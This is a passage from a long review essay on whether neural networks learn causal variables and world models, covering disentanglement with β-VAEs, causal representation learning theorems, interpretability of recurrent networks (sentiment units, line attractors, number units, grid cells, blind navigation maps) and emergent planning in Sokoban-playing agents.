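Researchers can use labels to pick out the runs that happened to turn out well, but these methods are meant to work without labels. The team looked for a substitute, such as the reconstruction error or the total correlation, and found none that reliably identified the good models. They also tried reusing settings that had scored well elsewhere. On a different dataset, with the same measure of disentanglement, the reused setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time. When the measure changed too, this fell to 54.9%, hardly better than chance.

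The team found no reliable sign that better-separated latents let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although that had been one of the main reasons for wanting them. This negative result is weaker than the others because few of the models had separated the factors well. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covers more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reaches the same conclusions.

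### How real networks break the tie

The theorem covers arbitrary models and data, but real images may have structure that a suitable network can exploit, as Locatello and colleagues point out. For example, the β-VAE adds independent noise to each latent, and Rolínek's group found that this noise gives a rotated set of latents a higher loss if the factors change the picture by different amounts. But a bias in the network only steers training toward one solution, and whether that solution is the true one also depends on the data.

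Theorists have since looked for properties of images that would guarantee this. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) studies the case where small changes in different factors alter the pixels in directions at right angles to one another (an orthogonal Jacobian). A linear example shows how this can rule out the rotation. Suppose a unit of *p* changes the pixels by a vector of length 4, and a unit of *s* changes them by a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The effects of *a* and *b* then have an inner product of (4² − 1²)/2 = 7.5. Vectors at right angles have an inner product of zero, so *a* and *b* fail the condition. If the vectors for *p* and *s* have the same length, the inner product is zero and the tie remains.

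*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also relies on how the factors act on the data. Its conditions barely restrict how often different values occur, so they can hold even when the factors are correlated.

These results are good evidence that the theorem doesn't make learning without labels hopeless. But they don't show that the learned factors are causes, because causes need not affect pixels in such a tidy way. For example, a brighter lamp and lighter paint both brighten the same wall, even though a person can easily change either one alone.

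### Factors that go together

In real data, the factors we care about are usually correlated. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues proved that when a model assumes independent latents, as the β-VAE does, a correlation can make the true factors a worse fit than a mixture of them.

Take height *h* and foot length *l*, rescaled to have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The combinations

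(*h* + *l*)/√2 and (*h* − *l*)/√2

have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and a covariance of zero. If the data are normal, these combinations are independent, so a model with one latent for overall size and another for the difference can fit the data perfectly. A model with separate, independent latents for height and foot length would produce too many short people with enormous feet. Here the independent variables and the ones that a person would want to change separately are different.

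The team trained 4,260 models to see whether the methods' other biases would overcome this. In pictures of simple three-dimensional objects, they made the size of the object go with the viewing angle. They then measured how hard it was to separate pairs of factors in the latents, where a higher score means more entanglement:

| Correlation between size and angle | Size and angle | Typical uncorrelated pair |
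|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When size and angle were strongly correlated, one latent typically tracked the two rising together, and another tracked departures from that pattern, much as in the example of feet and height. The effect was smaller on dSprites, where the score was 0.17 for angle and horizontal position when they were strongly correlated, compared with 0.13 for other pairs.

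A network can entangle two factors and still handle them in new combinations. One model that had mixed size and angle could reconstruct combinations that never occurred in its training data, and its codes for them extended the grid formed by the familiar ones. A little extra information also helped a lot. Labels for 100 images cut the worst score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect separation, even though the training data didn't identify that factor.

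### Squares on the right-hand side

The opposite failure is also possible, where a network separates the factors but can't recombine them. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites with some images missing, in three versions:

- One small group of images was missing, such as small ovals in one corner at certain angles.
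- Squares never appeared on the right, though they appeared on the left and other shapes appeared on the right.
- Nothing appeared on the right at all.

All the models could reconstruct the missing images in the easiest version, however badly they had separated the factors, but they all failed in the other two. The last failure is to be expected, since a model can't recombine a position that was absent from its training data, but separate latents should solve the case of the missing squares. Models with well-separated latents drew the most similar shape that had appeared on the right in training, and models with tangled latents tended to draw a blob in the correct place. Even a decoder given the true factors as input couldn't draw the squares.

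The encoder fails as well. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) used a partly supervised task to get almost perfectly separated latents, but the encoder still gave a square on the right a code that overlapped with those of familiar shapes. Whether a model failed depended on how the missing factors combine in the picture, and combinations with shape were especially hard. That may explain why Träuble's model handled new pairs of size and angle.

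Later measurements of β-VAEs show the same unevenness. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a classifier used the latents to identify shape and size. The scores are corrected for guessing, so 0% means chance:

| Dataset and factor | Ordinary test images | New combinations of shape and size |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 82% | 0% |
| dSprites, size | 66% | 62% |
| MPI3D, shape | 91% | 89% |
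| MPI3D, size | 77% | 4% |

DARLA's success with cans in pink rooms is not a counterexample, because its β-VAE had already seen that combination. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear.

A network can therefore represent separate variables without modeling how the world produces what we see. To draw a square on the right, it also has to treat "move it to the right" as an operation that works on any shape.

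### What does identify causes

Most research on causality starts with a list of variables, such as smoking and cancer, and examines which affects which. A system that receives only pixels first has to find the variables. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) identified this missing task in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*.

An intervention provides the information that passive images lack. In the example of the rotated factors, if someone makes the object larger by 1 and changes nothing else, only *s* changes in the true description, while in the rotated one *a* falls by 0.71 and *b* rises by 0.71. The learner can then reject the rotated description, but only if it has the information that the intervention affected a single factor. If the only control available moved and resized the object together, the learner would have no grounds for preferring *p* and *s*.

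Theorists call variables identifiable if the data determine them up to differences that don't matter. In the strictest version that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives, each learned variable *Z* corresponds to one true variable *Z*\*:

*Z*ⱼ = ψⱼ(*Z*\*_π(*j*))

Here π reorders the factors and each ψ is an invertible function. The network may list size third instead of first, or record the logarithm of size, but it may not mix size with position.

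Buchholz and colleagues proved one of the best-known theorems of this kind in 2023. It describes the world by two equations:

*Z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*Z*ᵢ + εⱼ

*X* = *f*(*Z*)

Each causal variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise, and the function *f* turns the variables into an image. The theorem assumes that:

- causes never form a loop, and their effects on one another are linear;
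- *f* may be nonlinear, but it adds no noise, and different values of the variables always give different images;
- for every variable, there is a set of images from a situation in which someone intervened on that variable alone.

Under these conditions, the images determine both the variables and the graph of which affects which. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targeted. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and colleagues showed that one clean intervention per variable is enough in a simpler setting where *f* is linear. They also showed that fewer are not enough in the worst case, so the demand for so many interventions isn't just a weakness of the proof.

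Other kinds of data can help in a similar way. Pairs of images from before and after a change helped in Träuble's experiments, and neighbouring video frames naturally provide such pairs. The order of events also helps. *TRACE* (2026) proves that the variables can be recovered from sequences if the way each one depends on the previous moment varies enough between settings.

An agent intervenes on its environment when it acts, which gives MuZero and Dreamer an advantage over a β-VAE trained only on images. The advantage is imperfect because the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues requires interventions on one variable at a time, and a single button press in a video game can move the player, shift the camera and wake an enemy.

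### Newer theorems and a test with real light

Recent work relaxes these conditions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) assumes no particular formula for *f* and allows situations to differ in more general ways. Its method recovers the entire causal graph, although a learned variable may still mix the true variable with some of its direct causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review (October 2026), concludes that changes between environments can identify both the variables and their relationships if the model limits what may change. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) cautions that identifying the variables tends to require stronger and less realistic assumptions than identifying the graph.

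*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests how well such methods work on real measurements. The apparatus is a small tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Its five settings are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers sampled these settings from a linear causal model, intervened on each in turn, and ran Buchholz and colleagues' method on 60,000 images.

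| | Recovery of the five factors (1 is perfect) | Errors in the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real images | 0.285 | 7.6 |

An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the real images, so the images did contain the information. The method probably failed because of noise from the lamp and the camera, which the simulation left out and the method's assumptions exclude. Methods based on other kinds of data also failed to recover the factors consistently. One of them couldn't separate the angles of the two filters, even with a sensor that measured one of them almost perfectly.

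The theorems explain what kind of data a learner needs, but the methods built on them don't yet work reliably on a lamp and two filters. A large network trained on varied experience might still pick up causal factors in some other way, but nobody can currently cite these theorems as a guarantee that it will.

### The same skull from two different networks

A latent layer is only a small part of a network, and the rest may be badly organized even if the output is perfect. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, which sets out the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be separate interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training a network towards a fixed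 objective tends to produce both.

Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures the way others breed dogs. Each picture comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour:

(*x*, *y*, √(*x*² + *y*²)) → (hue, saturation, brightness)

Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and recombined the networks that drew them. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues started a network with the same layout from new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the resulting picture looks identical.

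Since the input is only a position in the picture, each unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and distinct units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and the two halves match only at the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

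Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has the same orderly features in rotated form, like *a* and *b* above. They looked at the main directions of variation and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

I would not be fair to gradient descent, however, to treat the contest as an even one.

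The trained network was fitted to one picture, so its training did not reward handling other skulls. The evolved network descends from many pictures that people selected, and symmetry appeared among its ancestors long before the skull did. Gradient descent may not explain the difference either, because when researchers gave the evolutionary algorithm a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, it also produced bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy domain, and leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to unify the two halves.

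They see hints of the same problem in language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but correct answers alone can't show whether it had one procedure for counting or separate procedures that covered more cases.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects the hypothesis to causation by noting that two representations can match on everything observed and still predict different results from an intervention. The rotated factors have the same problem. But changing a weight intervenes on the network rather than on anything in the world, so the skull experiment is evidence about how easily a network could adapt and only indirect evidence about whether it understands causes.

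Two 2026 papers suggest the disorder is avoidable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units showed clearer parts and more symmetry. The method worked only near a certain number of layers, which varied by picture, and three standard ways of removing weights didn't help.

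In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for making that activity easy to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, where 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1. An ordinary transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the added network, the median run needed about a twelfth as many steps. Lehman and Stanley, who helped propose the hypothesis, are among the authors. The ordinary transformer did eventually solve new examples, and it developed regular internal patterns along the way, so gradient descent can find order without help, at least in a small domain with exact rules.

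### How far the β-VAE supports the argument

On dSprites, the variables that the β-VAE found include true causal factors, but this result depended largely on the dataset's design. Its makers included every combination of factors equally often, which removed all correlations between them, as a scientist does by randomising an experiment. A network trained on passive observations of the world lacks this advantage, and Träuble's results show how quickly it can then learn mixtures of the factors instead.

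A β-VAE also cannot represent one factor affecting another, because its loss treats the latents as independent. If it learned separate latents for the positions of a lamp and a shadow, changing the lamp's latent could produce a picture in which the lamp has moved but the shadow has not. In a causal model, moving the lamp would also move the shadow, but painting over the shadow would not affect the lamp.

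β-VAEs therefore give little support to the claim that the concepts networks learn match real causes. Systems that act, or that learn from sequences of events, have access to better evidence about causes. Whether they use it is a question about what they compute inside.

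## Variables and maps found inside recurrent networks

A recurrent network can use earlier inputs only if its memory keeps information about them, so the memory is a natural place to look for learned concepts. Most of this research dates from 2015 to 2019, when recurrent networks were among the best language models. Transformers have since replaced them, but the older networks were small enough for researchers to test every unit.

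### How the memory works and how to read it

In the simplest recurrent network, every new input rewrites the whole memory, which makes it hard to keep anything for long. Most researchers therefore used the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its units has a protected value *c* and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

*c*ₜ = *f* · *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* · *g*

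*h*ₜ = *o* · tanh(*c*ₜ)

The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old value remains, the input gate *i* sets how much of a new value *g* comes in, and the output gate *o* sets how much the rest of the network receives. Suppose a unit stores 0.8 when a quotation opens. With *f* at 1 and *i* at 0, it still holds 0.8 after 200 characters, but with *f* at 0.99 it holds only 0.11. Training adjusts the weights that control the gates, and nobody specifies what a unit should store.

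The easiest way to read such a memory is with a probe, but a probe alone can't show whether the network uses the information it reads. Suppose a memory holds two numbers, where the output depends only on the first and the second happens to match the number of letters in the sentence. A probe would read the letter count perfectly, yet setting the second number to zero would not change the output. Even an untrained network's memory contains traces of its input, so a probe's score means little without an untrained network for comparison.

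Fixed-point analysis starts from the network's update rule *F* instead. A fixed point is a memory state *h*\* that stays the same when no input arrives:

*h*\* = *F*(*h*\*, 0)

A recurrent network can store a memory by staying at a fixed point, so the arrangement of its fixed points shows what kind of quantity it can store. A few separate points can store a choice between a few options, while a continuous line of points can store a number.

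Researchers can also intervene by setting a unit to zero (ablation), holding it at a chosen value, or copying a whole memory into another network. If the behaviour stays the same, the result is hard to interpret because other units may hold the same information.

### Quotation marks and opinions

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. Some units tracked recognisable features of the text. One was active inside quotation marks. Another's activation started high on each new line and declined steadily, which is useful for predicting where the line will break. In the Linux code, some units tracked whether the text was inside a comment or the condition of an "if" statement, and how deeply it was indented.

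In one example, the quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters. Training passed gradients back through only 100 characters, so it could not directly reward a memory of that length. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. The best network predicted *War and Peace* better than a statistical model based on the previous 20 characters, with a loss of 1.077 against 1.195. But the team identified the cells by inspection and did not switch them off, so it is unclear how much the predictions depended on them.

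Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). They then used the values of these units as input to a simple classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Nearly all of the classifier's accuracy came from one unit. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of the film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%.

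The unit influences what the network writes. When the team held it at +1, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, although some still included a positive sentence. The network probably learned to track sentiment because a reviewer's opinion affects many of the words that follow, so tracking it lowers the loss. It is less clear why a single unit came to represent sentiment, since this network had no penalty like the one in a β-VAE to discourage it from using several.

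### Adding up evidence along a line

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, examined whole memories instead of single units. They trained four types of recurrent network to classify reviews from three datasets, this time with labels. To find fixed points, they started from memory states that occur during normal use and applied gradient descent to the state itself, minimising

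*q* = (1/*N*) ‖*h* − *F*(*h*, 0)‖²

where *N* is the number of units. This quantity is zero when the memory stops changing. For each type of network they found about 500 points where *q* was almost zero, and these lay close to a single curved line. One end of the line corresponded to a positive verdict and the other to a negative one.

Near a fixed point, a linear equation describes the memory well over one step:

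Δ*h*ₜ = *J* Δ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *K* *x*ₜ

Here Δ*h* is the distance from the fixed point, *x* is the new word, and *J* and *K* are tables of numbers calculated from the trained network. In most directions, *J* quickly shrinks any displacement. Along the line, *J* multiplies a displacement by a number λ very close to 1, so the state stays where the last word pushed it. This arrangement is called a line attractor because the state returns to the line but doesn't slide along it.

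An invented review reads, "The soup was delicious, but the waiter was horrible and the room was dirty." If "delicious" moves the state by +1.0, "horrible" by −1.4 and "dirty" by −0.7, and the other words have no effect, the state starts at 0, goes to 1.0, then to −0.4, and ends at −1.1, so the verdict is negative. After *k* more words, a word's effect is its original size times λᵏ. With λ = 0.999, 84% of the effect remains after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. With λ = 0.9, less than 1% would remain after 50 words, and only the end of the review would affect the verdict. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured a memory of roughly 1,000 words along the line.

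The networks were therefore mostly counting positive and negative words. Counting ignores word order, so "not bad" would count as bad. A much simpler model that also ignores word order did about as well. It scored 93.37% on Yelp, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM, and 88.53% on IMDB film reviews, higher than every recurrent network. The linear equation doesn't explain everything the networks do, because its errors build up over a document and make its predictions much worse than the network's.

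Part of what it leaves out is how words modify other words. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), researchers trained a network on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The network again had a line attractor, along with changes in other directions that faded after the modifier stopped applying. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how this structure extends to more categories. The fixed points form a line for two categories, fill a triangle for three, and fill a shape of *N* − 1 dimensions for *N*.

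Line attractors are good evidence that different networks can learn the same solution, since nearly every combination of network and dataset had one. They are weaker evidence that networks can learn a concept nobody specified, because these networks were trained on sentiment labels, and keeping a running total is an obvious way to judge sentiment.

### A circuit for grammatical number

In English, a verb must agree with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The boys near the car greet the guy." *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how a network trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text handles this agreement. The team counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. They then set each of the network's 1,300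 units to zero, one at a time.

Two units stood out:

| Type of sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet… | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets… | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boy greets… | 100% | Little change | Little change |

Unit 776 stores that the subject is plural, and unit 988 stores that it is singular. Removing either unit reduced the network's accuracy to roughly chance on the sentences that depended on that unit.

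The network still handled short sentences because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the units except the two number units. The probe identified the subject's number for the first few words but then failed, because these other units track the number of the most recent noun and switch when a new noun appears. A researcher who saw only the probe's early results might have concluded that these units handled long sentences too. Removing any single unit barely affected performance on easy sentences, but removing ten of the short-range units together did more damage than removing ten random units.

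The number units also need a signal for when to hold their values. The team used another probe to find units related to sentence structure. Removing these units as a group made agreement worse in sentences with an intervening noun. One of them, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb comes between them, and drops immediately afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. In the LSTM equation, that leaves *c*ₜ ≈ *c*ₜ₋₁, so the number units keep their values until the verb.

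Among the language studies, this one provides the best evidence that a network learned a mechanism as well as a variable. The probe, the ablations and the connections all identified the same small circuit, and the key findings held when the team retrained the network from different random starting weights. However, the circuit handles just one rule of grammar, and the team left clauses such as "the boy that the girls like" out of the main tests.

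### Grid cells and the training target

Researchers have also looked for variables that represent space. In the brains of rats and other mammals, a grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches any corner of an imaginary lattice of triangles covering the floor. A place cell fires at one or a few spots. Many neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

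In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's *x* and *y* coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, like the brain's grid cells, and others along one wall, like its border cells. In a square arena, the regularly spaced places tended to form a rectangular lattice, whereas those of real grid cells usually form a triangular lattice. The grids appeared only when the researchers added noise and a penalty on the units' activity.

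Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported a closer match to the brain. They trained a network to predict the activity of simulated place cells and cells that respond to head direction. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2%) had a hexagonal grid pattern of activity, and retraining the network 100 times gave similar proportions. The grids did not appear without dropout, a training method that randomly silences units, here half of the layer at each step.

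The team then made the network part of an agent that had to find a goal in a virtual arena. Each time the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of its grid layer. When the researchers replaced this stored code with the code for another location, the agent went to that location and circled it, although nothing was there. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed navigation more than silencing units without a grid pattern. These interventions show that the agent used its spatial code.

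In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued that the grids resulted more from the researchers' choices than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a square arena. Most succeeded, with errors below 10 cm, but few developed grids, even though the team counted a network as possibly having grids if a single unit passed the test.

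The result depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did those whose targets were simulated place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. Grids appeared when the simulated place cells had a ring of negative activity around the central peak, a feature that real place cells lack.

A theory by Sorscher and colleagues explains why the ring matters. Training makes the network's units interact roughly according to how the targets overlap. In a simplified version, the interaction at distance *d* is a narrow bell curve minus a wider one:

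*f*(*d*) = *A* exp(−*d*²/2σ²) − *B* exp(−*d*²/2τ²)

This interaction amplifies waves of activity of some lengths more than others. The most amplified wave has length 2π/*k*, where

*k*² = 2 ln(*A*σ³/*B*τ³) / (σ² − τ²)

If σ is 10 cm, τ is 20 cm and *B* is half of *A*, the pattern repeats about every 65 cm. Doubling both widths doubles this to about 131 cm. If *B* is zero, activity becomes uniform and no grid forms. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, the grid spacing also grew with the width of the targets, so the programmer had in effect chosen the spacing. When they gave the artificial place cells varied sizes and several active spots each, as in real brains, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

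Sorscher's group replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory already implies that only some targets produce grids, so many of the failures don't count against it. But Schaeffer's team had also searched within the range where the theory predicts grids, using targets made by subtracting one bell curve from another. Only one of 1,086 runs gave grids as clear as those from the best target, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did not. In a 2023 follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

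Other researchers have looked for a more reliable way to produce grids. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity input so that a step of a given length changes the network's internal code by the same amount in every direction. Hexagonal grids then appear in several types of recurrent network. This helps explain the grids, but the rescaling is another condition that people have to add.

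Researchers still debate the purpose of grid cells. Theories cited in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) include that they are an error-correcting code or a by-product of learning concepts. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites work by Lepperød's group on virtual agents in which other cells, not the grid cells, were responsible for path integration.

Schaeffer's criticism of the claim that grids arise naturally from learning to navigate is persuasive. It does not undermine the finding that recurrent networks can track position, since almost all of them did. But these networks were trained to track position, so they provide little evidence about whether a map would form in a network that wasn't trained to produce one.

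### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A later experiment rewarded agents only for reaching a goal and making progress towards it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) placed the agents in virtual copies of real houses and gave them the goal's position relative to the start. The agents had no vision or touch. Their only other input was their own position and heading, so they could detect a wall only when they failed to move forward.

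The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, by routes 62.9% as efficient as the shortest ones. A hand-written wall-following rule, given perfect advice on whether to turn left or right, was 46% efficient. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. A probe detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and with 96% accuracy from only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

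To find out what else the memory held, the team let one agent complete a journey and copied its final memory into a second agent, which then made the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts, left out the first agent's detours, and reached an efficiency of 85.0%. With an empty memory, its own training gave it an efficiency of about 72%, so the copied memory added about 13 percentage points. The memory helped just as much on the journey back from the goal to the start, which would be hard to explain if it held only a list of the original turns.

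Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true open spaces overlap by the total area they cover. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. If both the predicted and true plans marked 100 squares as open, about 49 squares would match for the trained agent and 22 for the untrained one. The plans are rough, and the network that drew them had also learned what houses usually look like. For example, it drew a second wall parallel to a known one, making a corridor.

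This is stronger evidence of a learned world model than the grid cells are. The team neither rewarded the agents for building a map nor designed the network to build one, and the transplant showed that an agent could act on the stored information. But the team did not work out how the network builds the map. The map is also selective, since the agents tended to forget detours that didn't help them reach the goal.

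Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memories of agents with depth cameras. They suspect that maps form only when the task has no easier solution, and a camera provides one. If so, better senses can make a network less likely to learn a world model. Proponents of the argument for general intelligence can't assume that every capable agent has a world model of this kind.

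### Beyond the training task

How well a learned variable works in new environments seems to depend on how varied the training was. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. This fits Branwen's conjecture that networks memorise first and learn a general procedure only when there is too much to memorise.

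The other networks also worked in some conditions that differed from their training. The error of Cueva and Wei's network stayed stable on paths thousands of times longer than those in training, although the network relied on encounters with the walls to correct itself. Banino's agent could navigate mazes about one and a half times as large as those it had trained in, while comparison agents without grid-like units did much worse.

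The network with the sentiment unit did less well on unfamiliar subjects. Its accuracy on Yelp reviews was 95.22%, slightly below that of a simple classifier based on short sequences of words, and extra labelled examples hardly helped. Radford and colleagues point out that hospitality and atmosphere come up in business reviews but rarely in product reviews. The network was also poor at judging whether two image descriptions had similar meanings.

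These networks support the claim that training can produce useful variables that nobody specified, and in the best cases the interventions show that the networks use them. But each network learned variables for only one kind of task, and neither the network with the number units nor the blind agent can do the other's task. Within its own task, the blind agent comes closest to the flexibility that general intelligence requires, because it learns the layout of a new house in its memory while its weights stay fixed.

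## Planning and learning procedures found inside recurrent agents

Ordinary training can give a blind agent a map, but the agent also needs a procedure for using it to choose a route. The argument for general intelligence would be stronger if ordinary training also produced such procedures, for example for planning a route or learning an unfamiliar task. Researchers have found both kinds in recurrent agents whose designers had not programmed them in.

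### An agent that solves puzzles without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, the puzzle from Hamrick's tests of MuZero, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a model-free agent on 900,000 puzzles, each with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned reward for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and received a small penalty for every step.

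Its network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is an LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights for every square. In the most successful version, the network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Unlike MuZero, it has no built-in model or search procedure.

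The DRC solved more new puzzles than several networks whose designers had copied the structure of a planning method:

| Network | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| DRC | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep image network with no memory | 96% |
| Ordinary image network | 92% |
| I2A, built around imagined sequences of moves | 84% |
| LSTM without the board layout | 74% |
| ATreeC, built around a search tree | 57% |
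| VIN, built around a standard planning calculation | 56% |

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. The DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5% when the board had seven boxes instead of four. The team also gave trained agents up to ten extra "thinking steps" at the start of a puzzle, when they could see the board but not move. These steps raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5% but did not help a plain LSTM.

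A large collection of rules of thumb might pass the same tests, so other researchers trained their own DRC agents and looked inside.

### Pacing before the first push

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Every step reduced its reward, so training should have removed this behavior unless it was useful. They suspected that the agent was gaining time to work on its plan.

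Most of the circles began within the first five steps of a puzzle. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of those early circles. When the team replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the puzzles. The team also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still, while the total steps spent on delays stayed about the same.

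The delay probably helps by preventing greedy mistakes. In puzzles that the agent solved only with extra thinking, the agent without it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes. A probe that read planned box moves from the agent's memory also showed the plan improving about 60% faster during a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere. Some circles may still be accidents, since the rates of improvement in the two cases overlapped.

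### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

For the first condition, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, yet they did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. The combined answers for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

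Changes in these routes gave evidence that the agent evaluates them. It sometimes started with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one, or reassigned a box to a different target. Over five thinking steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour kept improving, although the board stayed the same.

To test whether the agent acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's memory by adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

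| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often in some runs, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The probe's patterns were much more reliable, and in the examples the team showed, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the new route.

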